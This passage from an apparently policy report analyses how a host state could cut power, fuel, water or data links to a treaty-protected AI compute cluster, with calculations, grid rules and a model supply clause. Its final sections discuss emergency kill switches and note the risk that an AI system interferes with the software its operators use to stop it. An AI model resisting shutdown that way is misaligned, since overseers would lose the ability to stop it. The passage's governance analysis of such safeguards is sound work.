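Both papers recommend that departing guests be able to move their data and software to another provider, and the World Economic Forum asks for a documented migration plan. This works well for Estonia's registers, which can run on ordinary servers elsewhere, but it helps an AI customer less. The customer can quickly copy a trained model out of the country, but the copy is of limited use without another cluster to run it on, and the customer went abroad because clusters were scarce.

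### Legal control without physical control

In March 2026 drone strikes hit AWS data centres in the Gulf, and the debate about digital embassies intensified. Nighat, a researcher at the Aapti Institute in Bengaluru, describes the data embassy as "a bet that legal jurisdiction can substitute for physical control". Her point applies equally to electricity, because even if a treaty makes it unlawful to cut off the supply, whoever controls the substation can still do so.

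She also argues that a government can depend on foreign companies even where it has legal control. She notes that Microsoft, Dell EMC, Ericsson and Telia contributed to Estonia's model, and that Saudi Arabia's plans rely on American chips and cloud platforms. In her view, a data embassy therefore fails if it lacks a sound treaty, a stable host or cooperative companies. The Tony Blair Institute partly agrees, warning that a host's legal guarantees may not protect a guest from embargoes or from a provider's decisions about who gets computing power.

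Nighat's criticism is too strong for a backup, because Estonia could lose its room in Luxembourg and still have its registers at home. Estonia also controls the encryption, so Luxembourg could hold the machines without being able to read the data. Legal immunity is also useful because it stops local courts and police from demanding the data in ordinary cases. Such demands are probably a more common danger than a hostile government cutting off the power.

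The criticism is much harder to answer for AI computing, because the guest goes abroad for computing power, which encryption can't protect. The World Economic Forum recommends confidential computing, which shields data from a machine's operator even while the chips are processing it, but the host can still cut off the electricity.

The Tony Blair Institute accepts that the credibility of these agreements under pressure "is uncertain". It expects routine pressure, such as tariffs, regulatory delays or compliance checks during a trade dispute, as well as crises. The institute also notes that when a computer system abroad fails, outsiders may not be able to tell a technical fault from a political decision.

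### No AI cluster has an international organisation's status

By December 2026 no large AI cluster was publicly known to have the full legal status of an international organisation's premises. CERN and ITER each have a founding treaty, legal personality, inviolable premises and an agreement with the host state. The data embassies in Luxembourg have inviolable rooms, but each belongs to a single foreign state and stores data on a small scale. The Gulf campuses have megawatts of power capacity but no such treaties.

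The supercomputers that European states fund together probably come closest to a jointly owned computing cluster with CERN's status. An EU body, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, owns several of them, and EU law protects its property from seizure. But national computing centres house and run the machines, which draw far less power than the largest AI clusters. To create a cluster with CERN's status, states would have to found an organisation to own it and negotiate its headquarters agreement, including the electricity clause that Estonia and Luxembourg left out of their hosting agreement.

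## How long an AI cluster runs after the host cuts supply

No treaty has yet protected an AI cluster, so the effects of a cut-off can only be estimated with a worked example. Suppose several states jointly own a cluster that draws a steady 500 megawatts (MW) from the host's grid, on premises the host's officers may not enter. That is large but no longer unusual. New Carlisle can already draw about twice as much for its computers alone, and Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 MW in 2028. Epoch AI usually estimates a site's total draw by adding a percentage to the computers' draw for cooling and other overheads, about 20% at sites run by the largest cloud companies and 40% elsewhere. On that basis, the example cluster's computers would draw roughly 360–420 MW.

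The calculations below use round engineering values for batteries, engines, fuel and water. A real site's figures could easily be a fifth higher or lower, but the conclusions would hold even with much larger errors.

### The first five minutes

When the host opens the breaker, batteries take over within a fraction of a second. Operators normally size them to cover the time that backup engines need to start. Five minutes at full load takes:

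500 MW × 5/60 hours ≈ 42 megawatt-hours (MWh)

Running the cluster through a 12-hour night would take 6,000 MWh, 144 times the stored 42 MWh, so owners rely on engines for longer outages. Operators can make the stored energy last longer by switching equipment off. It lasts 50 minutes at 50 MW and more than eight hours at 5 MW, which may be enough power for data storage, security and communications.

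Cooling has to continue while the engines start. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and a million litres of chilled water can absorb the heat from a 500 MW site for only about a minute and a half before warming by 10°C. Unless the batteries also run the pumps, the chips have to shut down almost at once.

Running the whole site on diesel would take 167 engines of 3 MW each, plus spares. An owner who wants the cluster only to train AI models might leave out most of the engines, because training can pause. That cluster would stop working when its batteries ran down.

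### A tanker every 14 minutes

At about 0.26 litres of diesel for each kilowatt-hour, the cluster would need at full load:

500,000 kW × 24 hours × 0.26 litres ≈ 3.12 million litres a day

A day's fuel would fill 104 road tankers of 30,000 litres, so one would have to arrive every 14 minutes, day and night. Every tanker would use the host's roads, and most would load at a port or refinery on its territory. The host could limit the cluster's power just by slowing the tankers. If police at a checkpoint let one through every half hour, the deliveries would support only about 230 MW.

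Larger tanks would keep the cluster running longer, but they take a long time to fill. A 30-day reserve is about 94 million litres of diesel, which ten tankers a day would take more than ten months to deliver. To match the three months of diesel that the UN mission had in Eritrea, the cluster would need about 280 million litres.

An embassy with a 100-kilowatt generator is much easier to keep running. The generator burns 26 litres an hour, and the cluster would burn a full day of that supply in 17 seconds. A 2,000-litre tank lasts the embassy three days, and supporters with a van could keep the generator going by delivering about 31 jerrycans a day.

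The cluster's operators would have to decide quickly what to switch off:

| What stays on | Power | Diesel a day | How long 3.12 million litres lasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 500 MW | 3.12 million litres | 1 day |
| A reduced service to users | 50 MW | 312,000 litres | 10 days |
| Storage, security and communications | 5 MW | 31,200 litres | 100 days |
| The embassy, for comparison | 0.1 MW | 624 litres | Nearly 14 years |

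The cluster could therefore survive a long siege under guard, but with its chips idle, it could not do the work its members built it for.

### Water and gas

If the host cuts off the water but leaves the power on, the effect depends on how the site is cooled. Many data centres evaporate water in cooling towers, which takes about 1.5 litres for each kilowatt-hour of heat. If the towers carried away all the cluster's heat, they would evaporate 18 million litres a day, and the operators would have to flush away more to stop minerals building up. A 10-million-litre tank would last about 13 hours. Replacing the mains supply by road would take 600 tankers a day, nearly six times as many as delivering the diesel would.

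A site can circulate the same water through sealed pipes and cool it with fans. It then needs very little new water, so cutting off the supply gives the host little leverage. But the fans and chillers need more electricity on hot days, when the grid is most likely to be short of it.

A site that generates 500 MW of its own electricity from pipeline gas at 40% efficiency needs 1,250 MW of heat from fuel, or about 3 million cubic metres of gas a day. If the host closed a valve 10 kilometres away, the gas left in a pipe half a metre wide would run the site for about 25 minutes as the pressure fell from 50 to 25 atmospheres. The generators might need a higher pressure than that and so stop sooner.

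Natural gas takes up about one six-hundredth of the space when liquefied, so a day's supply would fit in 5,000 cubic metres of insulated tanks. Refilling them by road would again take more than 100 tankers a day.

### Interrupted training and interrupted services

Training a large model can take months, and operators regularly save its state so they can resume after a fault. If they save every hour and the power fails without warning, they lose half an hour of work on average and an hour at most. The cluster uses 250 MWh of electricity in half an hour at full load.

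Five minutes of battery power could be enough to save a training run with almost no loss of progress. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. The full training state is several times larger, perhaps 14 terabytes. To save that in five minutes, the storage system must write about 47 gigabytes a second, which is realistic for a cluster of this size.

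Even with a saved copy, a ten-day cut-off delays the model by at least ten days, plus the time to restart the machines and replace any that fail. The owners also keep paying for chips that newer ones will outperform within a few years. A cut-off may therefore be enough for a host that only wants to slow the project down.

If the only copy is on site, it is safe from a power cut, but the owners cannot use it until the supply returns. Staff could carry the 14 terabytes away on a few drives if the host let them leave, but they would need another cluster with hundreds of megawatts to resume elsewhere.

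A service that runs on the cluster stops when the computers do. If tax offices or hospitals in the member states relied on the cluster, the cut-off would disrupt them within seconds. The member states would therefore be under more pressure to make concessions to the host than if they used the cluster only for training.

### Less power, or no data link

A host can slow or stop computing without disconnecting the site. Suppose 40 MW of a 500 MW supply goes to pumps, storage, networks and other equipment that must run whatever the chips are doing. If the host halves the supply to 250 MW, the chips and their cooling get 210 MW of their usual 460, or 46%, and the training run takes roughly twice as long. Operators can reduce the delay by running each chip at lower power, because speed usually falls by less than power does. If the host cuts the supply to 40 MW, all computing stops, but the host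 can still truthfully say that it never disconnected the cluster.

Short, repeated power cuts stop the cluster for longer than the cuts themselves last. If the power fails for an hour six times a day and each restart takes two hours, the cluster works for only six hours a day, although it has electricity for 18. Good batteries and engines would cover such gaps at first, but the engines would burn 780,000 litres of diesel a day.

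Losing the data links has almost the opposite effect from losing power. Services to users stop at once, but a training run can continue without any outside connection if its data and all its chips are on site and enough engineers are inside to supervise it.

If the host slows the cluster's outside links instead of cutting them, services suffer less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines this kind of limit as a way for governments to check that a group of chips isn't secretly contributing to a large training run. In its example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but only a slow link to the outside. The link can carry text answers, but not the much larger stream of updates that separate groups of chips exchange when they train one model together. A host could impose the same limit on a treaty-protected cluster by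 disabling most of its data cables, which would prevent the cluster from training models jointly with sites in other countries.

Sending text to users takes little network capacity. If each user receives 50 word fragments a second at about 4 bytes each, a million simultaneous users need 1.6 gigabits a second, before overheads. One optical fibre can carry that easily. An emergency satellite link of 100 megabits a second could serve tens of thousands of users, although the dish would probably need the host's permission. Sending the trained model over the same link would take nearly two days, and sending the full training state would take about 13 days.

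### Priority at 500 megawatts

A host can easily give an office the same priority as an essential agency, but doing so for this cluster is much harder. If the host is 500 MW short on a hot evening and keeps the cluster on, it has to disconnect about 400,000 homes, assuming each uses the American average of 1.2 kilowatts. Operators usually rotate such cuts, so in a six-hour shortage, 1.2 million homes would each lose power for two hours. Some of the people in those homes would depend on air conditioning or medical equipment. A judge might doubt that the negotiators meant the promise to go that far.

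The usual wording gives the host another way to avoid supplying the cluster, because it compares the facility's needs with similar needs of government agencies, and few ministries have anything similar to 400 MW of AI chips. The comparison would help the cluster if the host ran a large AI cluster for its own military and kept it on through the shortage. Otherwise, the clause most clearly covers the few megawatts for safety, storage and communications, which are comparable to the needs of a government building.

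### Rules for disconnecting large data centres

Some grid rules already put large data centres near the front of the queue for disconnection. In Texas, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, passed in 2025, covers the area run by the grid operator ERCOT, which includes most of the state. It sets up several ways to reduce a large customer's demand:

| Measure | Which customers | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
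| Disconnection as part of load shedding | Those connected at transmission voltage after 31 December 2025, except critical industrial customers and critical gas facilities | Once load shedding has begun |
| An order to run backup generation or reduce demand | New or expanded sites above 75 MW whose backup can meet at least half their demand and can't export power | After ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy |
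| Paid reductions | Volunteers with demand of at least 75 MW | Before an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice |

The law's 75 MW threshold does not apply to the load-shedding measure, which has no minimum size. The state's regulator can lower the threshold for the backup orders. According to a Texas Legislature analysis of the bill, the purpose is to protect households by making large customers share in load shedding. The utility must install any necessary equipment before it connects the customer and coordinate the reduction with the customer as far as feasible. The example cluster would fall under both compulsory measures if it had enough backup engines.

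PJM runs the grid in all or parts of 13 eastern and midwestern US states and Washington, D.C. On 26 January 2026, the Department of Energy issued an order that let PJM direct data centres and other large customers to use their backup generation (*Federal Power Act Section 202(c)*, 2026). PJM could do this only as a last resort before or during a level 3 energy emergency alert, the stage at which operators interrupt ordinary customers. The department's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) gave PJM the same power for 18–20 May.

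The Department of Energy issued another order for a heatwave at the start of July. PJM nearly had to use it during the evening peak on 2 July, according to *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), which extended the order to 7 July. The department issued a further order on 14 July.

The May and early July orders exempt backup generation for critical needs, such as those of hospitals, defence sites, air traffic control and water treatment. They do not mention international organisations, but the exemption also covers "other similar facilities", so a UN office with a clinic or a security control room might qualify. An operator would have difficulty arguing that a cluster training a model is similar to a hospital.

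Under these rules, a cluster that buys engines to survive a political cut-off becomes subject to orders that don't apply to sites without backup. If PJM called on the cluster for six hours on each of four hot days, the engines would burn about 3.12 million litres, a full day's reserve. The host could cut the power a week later, before tankers had replaced the fuel. Texas also requires large sites to disclose their backup generation to the utility, which passes the information to ERCOT. A hostile official with access to such records could estimate how long a site would last.

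In its *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026), filed in August, PJM proposed reducing supply first to new customers of 50 MW or more that hadn't brought enough new generation to the grid. The reductions could start at the first alert level, well before the last-resort stage in the federal orders. PJM also proposed a register of large customers listing their location, backup generation and fuel type.

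The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity, rejected most of the plan on 9 October. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that the commission found that the curtailment plan intruded on the states' powers and might be discriminatory. Grid operators submitted new filings in November (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). PJM proposed to study requests from large customers and new power plants together in a one-year review, while other operators concentrated on matters such as flexible demand and rules for customers to bring their own generation. The order in which customers would be disconnected was therefore still unsettled in much of the United States in December 2026, and the rules could change before a treaty cluster that relied on them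 opened.

Operators also worry about large data centres that leave the grid without warning. Savalia (2026) reports in *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that data centres took 3,000 MW of demand off PJM's system within seconds in 2026, and expects mandatory rules to keep such sites connected through brief disturbances. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that in November PJM and NERC, the body that sets North American reliability standards, each sent FERC proposals on reliability and large computing loads.

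A sudden loss of demand leaves power plants producing too much, which pushes up the grid's frequency and can make generators trip. PJM could absorb the loss of one 500 MW cluster, but a country like Jordan would lose about an eighth of its peak load at once. Its grid operator would have good reason to reduce the supply in stages, which would give the cluster time to save its work. Savalia's example also shows that a cluster can disconnect from the grid by itself when its equipment reacts to a dip in voltage, so the owners should check their own records before accusing the host.

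### Telling a shortage from a pretext

A host in a dispute with the cluster's owners could wait for a hot evening, disconnect the site and blame a power shortage, which might be real.

The American emergency of May 2026 shows how hard it can be to separate the causes of a power shortage. PJM's *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)* (2026) cited "atypically hot mid-May weather conditions". PJM, the grid operator, expected less than 5,800 MW of reserves at the peak on 18 May. But Utility Dive reported that it also expected more than 40,000 MW of power plants to be offline for planned work, since owners usually do maintenance in spring. PJM had recalled the plants it could, and nobody has suggested that it arranged the shortage. A host with a state-owned power company could arrange one by closing several plants for repairs in the same week.

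The size of the grid affects how suspicious a disconnection looks. Disconnecting the example cluster alone would have made little sense in PJM that day, because it would have added less than a tenth to the grid's reserves. In Jordan, disconnecting the same 500 MW could cover the whole shortfall.

Several kinds of grid data would help the owners judge the host's explanation:

| Record | Suggests a shortage | Suggests a pretext |
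| --- | --- | --- |
| Reserve forecasts | The operator published a warning before the cut | Reserves were ample, or the operator revised the forecast afterwards |
| Power plants out of service | Breakdowns, and plants called back from maintenance | Working plants stood idle |
| Trade with neighbours | The host imported what it could | The host was exporting power |
| Other large customers | Comparable sites also lost supply | Only the cluster did |
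| Reconnection | Soon after reserves recovered | After several more days, or after a political concession |

None of these is conclusive alone. A host might export power because a contract requires it, or because a weak line keeps the power from reaching the cluster's region. Two neighbouring clusters in Texas could be treated differently only because one connected before the end of 2025.

The grid's frequency, which anyone can measure from an ordinary socket, can also help test a host's claim that a power shortage forced the cut. Frequency falls when demand exceeds generation, so a deep fall just before the cut supports the claim. A steady frequency is weaker evidence against it, because a competent operator disconnects customers before the frequency drops.

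Most of the other records belong to the grid operator, which may answer to the government that the owners suspect. American rules reduce this problem by requiring operators to involve others. Before requesting a level 3 alert, an operator must bring all available generation online and use its agreements for reducing demand. The regional coordinator must tell neighbouring operators about an emergency within 30 minutes of being notified. Under the July order, PJM also had one day to send the Department of Energy a list of the backup generators it had used. If a host's operator had told its neighbours nothing and had not brought its spare generation online or reduced demand, its claim of an emergency would be hard to believe. A host whose grid has no connections abroad might leave no outside record.

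The host's motive can also change during the outage. Suppose the host disconnects the cluster at 6 p.m. because of a real power shortage. Reserves recover by 11 p.m., but the host keeps the cluster disconnected for nine more days, citing "technical checks". The owners' complaint is weak for the first evening but much stronger for the days that follow. But a site with two days of diesel at full load would run out on the third evening, when technical checks would still be a plausible explanation.

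## Ways to loosen the host's hold, and reasons to keep it

The owners of a 500 MW cluster could try to avoid depending on the grid operator by generating their own electricity. Many American developers plan to do this, mainly because a grid connection can take years. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a study for the research firm Cleanview, counted 59 US data centres in mid-2026 that planned about 90,000 MW of their own generation. Only about 2,000 MW was running, and 1,498 MW of that came from gas turbines at xAI's two Colossus sites near Memphis. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) also gives a figure of 2,000 MW for on-site gas power running at data centres worldwide, with 114,000 MW planned.

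### Gas, sunlight or uranium

Vantage Data Centers has run a site in Virginia entirely on its own gas turbines since September 2025, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. The local utility had told the company that a connection would take many years. But the site still gets its gas from outside, and the authorities have to permit the turbines.

Oracle and OpenAI have run into both problems at Project Jupiter, a data centre under construction in southern New Mexico. Its planned 2,450 MW power plant needs a gas pipeline, which the Texas company Energy Transfer first described as a $60 million project. In March 2026 the state's land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused to let the pipeline cross state trust land. She refused again in July (Schulz, 2026, *New Mexico land commissioner again rejects pipeline request for Project Jupiter*).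 Her reasons were the small revenue for the state and the environmental risk (D'Ammassa, 2026, *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again*).

In August, New Mexico's Supreme Court paused Project Jupiter's air-permit proceeding and an emergency authorisation to use water from a new well for construction (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico Supreme Court puts Project Jupiter air proceeding, emergency well authorization on hold*). The court lifted its stay on the air permit in September (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*). But Energy Transfer now expects the pipeline to be delayed until 2027. In October, the state's attorney general challenged the federal environmental review of the pipeline, writing that Project Jupiter "cannot function without the pipeline" (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review*).

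These officials used ordinary powers over land, air and water, with no intent to coerce a foreign government, and the project still lost months. A host with a political motive could use the same powers and give the same reasons, and a treaty that promised only electricity would not stop it. Owners can reduce the risk by obtaining every permit before they ship any chips, although the host could still refuse to renew one.

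Solar panels need no fuel, but they take up a lot of land. Masdar, Abu Dhabi's state-owned renewable-energy company, is building a plant that should supply a constant 1,000 MW from 2027, using 5,200 MW of panels and 19,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) of batteries. The site covers 90 square kilometres and the plant will cost around $6 billion, according to pv magazine (2025). A plant half that size would suit the cluster. It would cover 45 square kilometres, about three-quarters of the area of Manhattan, and cost about $3 billion.

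Its batteries could run the cluster for 19 hours, enough for a desert night but not a week of cloud. In Germany, solar panels produce only about 2.5% of their rated output in December. To cover its consumption that month, the cluster would need roughly 20,000 MW of panels, which would take up about 350 square kilometres.

Few hosts would bar their police from that much land. If the panels stood outside the protected site, the host could cut the cable between them and the cluster. The owners would also depend on the manufacturers for replacement parts. The Chinese company Sungrow (2026) is to supply 7,500 MWh of the Masdar plant's batteries. A plant like this can therefore reduce dependence on the host but add some dependence on China.

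A nuclear reactor could run longest without fuel deliveries. A 500 MW reactor uses about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium a year and usually refuels every 18 to 24 months, so if the host blocked the next delivery, the reactor might still run for more than a year. But the host's nuclear regulator would have to license and inspect the reactor, and would need the power to shut it down. Regulators also normally require an outside electricity connection, because the fuel still needs cooling after the reactor stops. The cluster would need another source of power during refuelling, which takes several weeks.

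| Source of a constant 500 MW | What it needs | How the host could still stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gas turbines | A pipeline and an air permit | Close the pipeline or withdraw the permit |
| Solar panels in a desert | 2,600 MW of panels, 9,500 MWh of batteries and 45 square kilometres | Refuse the land, cut the cable or hold up parts |
| A reactor | Fuel, a licence and cooling for about 1,000 MW of waste heat | Suspend the licence or restrict the cooling water |

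### A second grid or a second host

The owners could instead connect the cluster to two countries' grids. CERN has two such connections, but its Swiss one is too small to run the accelerators. The cluster's second line would have to carry the full 500 MW, and the neighbouring country would need that much spare power. Unless the site touched the border, the line would also cross the host's territory, where the host could disconnect it.

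A site on the border with a substation on each side would remove that weakness, and the two governments would have to act together to black it out. This arrangement would not protect the cluster from a fault that spread between the grids, like the one that cut power in Spain and Portugal almost simultaneously on 28 April 2025.

Spreading the cluster over several hosts protects it better, but the owners have to buy more chips. To keep 500 MW running after the loss of any one of *n* equal sites, they need:

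total capacity = 500 MW × n ÷ (n − 1)

That is 1,000 MW with two sites, 750 MW with three and 625 MW with five. The extra chips could do less urgent work until a site was lost.

The sites also need up-to-date copies of the work. The training state in the earlier example was 14 terabytes, which takes about 19 minutes to send at 100 gigabits a second. If the operators save and send a copy every hour, they lose at most about 80 minutes of training in a sudden cut-off. The Tony Blair Institute recommends that governments decide in advance who may order a switch to another site. Without such a rule, the members could spend days arguing about whether the cut-off was serious enough to justify switching.

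Training one model across distant sites is harder than training it in one place. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a joint AI project led by the United States and considers spreading its cluster over several countries. He expects that to cost more, run less efficiently, weaken information security and make monitoring harder. The owners could avoid some of the inefficiency by training at one site and keeping the others for recovery and services, but a thief could still steal the model from any of several sites.

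Several hosts may also share a weakness. A gas shortage can affect a whole continent, as it did in Europe in 2022, and allied governments may impose the same sanctions on the same day. The company that runs the sites may be another shared weakness. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Yi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) reviews 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and argues that governments can regulate computing abroad through the companies that operate it. If one American company ran the cluster's sites in three countries, an order from Washington might stop all three.

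Stocks of fuel and spare parts are cheaper than another site, and they give the owners time to use their other remedies. The owners could store about 6.6 million litres of diesel to keep a 50 MW service running through a three-week dispute. They should also buy spare high-voltage transformers, which can take two years or more to replace. Once the spares are on site, the host can't delay them at customs. The owners still need the host's fire and environmental permits to keep these stocks.

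### Contracts, money and fast arbitration

A stronger supply clause costs much less than a power plant. It could specify the number of megawatts, as ITER's agreement does, and require the host to "secure" them, as the Netherlands promised the Lebanon tribunal. The host could then no longer blame a private utility for an outage, but it could still cut the power, so the clause's value would depend on how well it could be enforced.

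A direct contract with the utility adds a price, technical standards and compensation for ordinary failures. It gives much less protection against the government, because a supplier can usually avoid liability if a new law makes supply illegal. The owners could gain some of that protection if the government guaranteed the contract, because it would then still owe compensation when a ban excused the utility.

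The compensation has to be large to deter a cut-off. Thomas estimates that AI data centres can bring in $10–12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, a 500 MW cluster would bring in $5–6 billion a year, or about $15 million a day, so a guarantee of $450 million would cover 30 days of lost revenue. A bank outside the host state would have to hold the money and pay it out without the host's consent, because the host could freeze an account within its own territory.

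A small country might struggle to raise $450 million, but a rich government that considered the cluster a threat could think it worth paying that much to stop it. The terms must also exempt real shortages, or the host would have a financial reason to cut power to homes before reducing the cluster's supply.

The members could also threaten to withhold something the host wants, such as its share of the computing. This threat wouldn't work if the whole cluster is in the host's territory, because a host that cuts the power has already given up its share. If there are sites elsewhere, the other members can keep using them and exclude the host. Members that make chips or chipmaking equipment could also stop deliveries to the host's own data centres.

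Any payment or penalty depends on someone deciding quickly whether the host broke its promise. The International Chamber of Commerce's rules provide for emergency arbitrators, who normally issue an order within 15 days of receiving the case file. A panel appointed in advance could work faster, since the main questions would be who opened the circuit breaker and whether the grid was short of power. Engineers could answer those in a few days if they had the operator's records.

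### A model clause

A supply clause for the cluster could combine several of these remedies:

> 1. The host state shall secure a continuous supply of 500 megawatts to the site and shall not obstruct its water, fuel, spare parts or data links. It is responsible if a supplier stops because of a law, an order or pressure from a public authority.
>
> 2. During an electricity shortage, the grid operator may reduce the supply in the same proportion as it reduces supply to other customers above 100 megawatts, but not below 50 megawatts. It shall give the panel its records within 24 hours and restore full supply within six hours of the shortage ending.
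>
> 3. No later law of the host state excuses a breach of this article.
>
> 4. The parties shall appoint a panel of two engineers and one lawyer before the site opens. The panel shall rule on an interruption within 72 hours of a complaint. Until it rules, the host state shall supply at least 50 megawatts.
>
> 5. A bank outside the host state shall hold a guarantee of 450 million US dollars. When the panel certifies a breach, the bank shall pay the owners 15 million dollars for each day the breach lasts. The host state shall, within 30 days, replace whatever the bank pays out.

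Suppose a minister orders the utility to disconnect the cluster at 6 p.m. on a Monday. The owners complain at once, and the panel finds a breach by 6 p.m. on Thursday. By comparison, the United States waited 41 days for an order from the International Court of Justice in the Tehran case. The bank pays $45 million for the first three days, then $15 million a day. But if the minister ignores the ruling and the host does not refill the guarantee, the money runs out after 30 days with the cluster still off. The host may also refuse to supply the 50 MW, so the owners would still need their own engines.

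The clause works better in a real shortage. Suppose the grid is short of 500 MW and its large customers, including the cluster, together use 2,000 MW. If the operator cuts the full 500 MW from these customers proportionally, each loses a quarter of its supply and the cluster keeps 375 MW of its 500 MW. The clause is a weaker promise than essential-agency priority, but a government could keep it without blacking out a city.

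If the cluster were a country's only customer above 100 MW, there would be no other customer to compare it with. The operator could cut its supply to 50 MW before reducing anyone else's. Owners who wanted more protection would have to pay for reserve power plants.

If the host's parliament banned companies from supplying the cluster, as Israel's did with UNRWA, the companies would probably obey. The panel could still find a breach, because paragraph 1 makes the host responsible for the effect of its laws and paragraph 3 prevents it from using the new statute as an excuse. The foreign bank could pay because the statute would not normally bind it.

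The ban might also fail in the host's own courts, depending on the country. The French and Dutch constitutions can give a treaty priority over a conflicting statute, so a judge there might order the companies to resume supply. An American judge might have to let the ban stand. The owners should therefore compare constitutions as well as electricity prices when they choose a host.

### A veto without the machines

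Cutting the power lets the host stop the cluster but not use it. To train its own model on the chips, the host would have to send people in and restore the electricity. To use the owners' model, it would also need the decryption keys if the stored copies were encrypted.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes another barrier. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would encrypt the model and divide it among the founding members, if technically feasible, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt it. American officials who entered a data centre in the United States would then have access to the chips, but could not use the model unless enough other governments cooperated.

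Cutting off utilities can still make a later seizure easier. Once the backup batteries and generators run out, the cameras and electronic locks fail and staff have less reason to stay. Israel seized UNRWA's Kalandia Training Centre seven months after the disconnections, although there is no evidence that the power cuts made the seizure easier.

Even without seizing the cluster, the host has a veto and can bargain with it. Suppose five countries own the cluster equally and vote four to one to train a model that the host opposes. The host can stop the training by cutting the power, then offer to restore it in return for a larger share of the computing. It may not even have to cut the power. The other four know how much a stoppage would harm them, so they might give way on budgets, appointments and other matters unrelated to safety.

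The host has the greatest bargaining advantage when it has large clusters of its own. If the United States stopped a shared cluster while American companies kept training elsewhere, the other members would fall behind and the United States would lose much less. A host with no other AI computing would also stop its own work if it shut down the shared cluster.

### Why some might want the host to keep a switch

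There are good reasons to leave someone outside the project able to stop it. The people who live near the cluster did not choose its managers, and the member governments might approve a training run that the host considers reckless. The host could also act if the managers hid a dangerous result from the members.

Another reason to leave the host in control of the power supply is that an AI system might interfere with the software its operators use to stop it. Chips can't compute without electricity, whatever software they run. The person who opens a breaker at a substation also doesn't need to understand the model or trust what it reports.

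*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes ways to halt work from inside a project run by the US government. Technical staff or leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and a board with legal authority from Congress could refuse permission to train a new model. These people would know more about the danger than a foreign energy minister. But someone in the project has to notice a problem and be free to act. An outside switch would be useful if the staff had been misled or their superiors had overruled them.

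The host may not be able to stop the work by cutting off electricity. If the cluster has two days of diesel, its generators will start when the host opens the breaker, and the chips will keep running. If another country has a copy of the model and enough chips, the work can continue there. These backups would protect the owners from coercion by the host, but they would also make an emergency stop less reliable.

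They could avoid part of this conflict by giving backup power only to storage, security, communications and the cooling needed for a safe shutdown. Cutting the power would then stop the AI chips within minutes without destroying the saved work. The host would keep its emergency stop, but also all its bargaining power, because restarting the chips would require the host's electricity.

### Sharing the switch

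The members could share control of the emergency stop. Forethought proposes placing half of the project's computing in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, and giving the leaders of all founding members access to kill switches. This is meant to prevent the United States from taking full control of the data centres after the project creates AGI.

The number of leaders who must agree makes a large difference. Forethought suggests nine founding members. Suppose each leader has a 2% chance of wanting an unjustified stop in a given year, and an 80% chance of agreeing to a justified one within an hour. If they decide independently, the results are:

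| Leaders needed | Chance of an unjustified stop in a year | Chance of a justified stop within an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 9 | About 17% | Over 99.99% |
| 3 of 9 | At most 0.06% | About 99.97% |
| 6 of 9 | Practically zero | About 91% |

Requiring three leaders to agree looks best on these invented figures. Real governments share intelligence and alliances, so three of them could make the same mistake or follow the same powerful partner. Requiring a few leaders to agree still protects against one reckless government, without the need to reach nearly all of them to order a stop.

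The switch could be in the chips instead of the power supply. Belfield describes chips that begin a training run only after every party has approved it cryptographically, which he calls "akin to distributing a veto". He also describes chips that slow down or stop unless they keep receiving signed approvals. Members could use this kind of control from abroad and leave the storage and cooling running. However, an attacker might defeat the hardware, and a host could stop the chips by blocking the approval messages. If each approval lasted 48 hours, the cluster could keep running through a short loss of communications, but members who withheld the next approval might wait two days for the cluster to stop.

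A shared switch lets more governments turn the cluster off, but they still can't keep it on if the host cuts the power. Even if the host agrees that three of nine leaders must approve a stop, its engineers can still open the breaker at the substation. The members would therefore also need a supply clause, with a rule that the host may open that breaker only for a grid emergency or an agreed stop.

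Existing proposals give this problem little attention. Forethought's proposal includes a draft treaty that fixes how much computing is located in the United States, but it contains neither the kill switches nor any host duty to provide electricity, water or police. The proposal suggests that governments could redirect energy supplies to the project, but does not consider that a host could also redirect them away from it. Belfield expects the US government to help the project secure land, permits and energy, and treats reliable electricity as a reason to choose one American site over another. That would help get the cluster built, but it is not a promise to the allies that the power will stay on. None of the seven safety features that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes deals with electricity supply.

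Scher and Thiergart suggest checking a country's declaration of its AI work by rerunning part of that work in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak secrets. Inspectors would also need to trust the power supply, since a host that expected an embarrassing result could cut the power before they finished.

Under Forethought's voting rules, the United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide most questions alone. Decisions such as releasing a model would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. If the United States lost such a vote, it could still cut power to half of the project's computing. The other hosts could respond by cutting power to the other half, and that threat might deter the United States better than a supply clause would.
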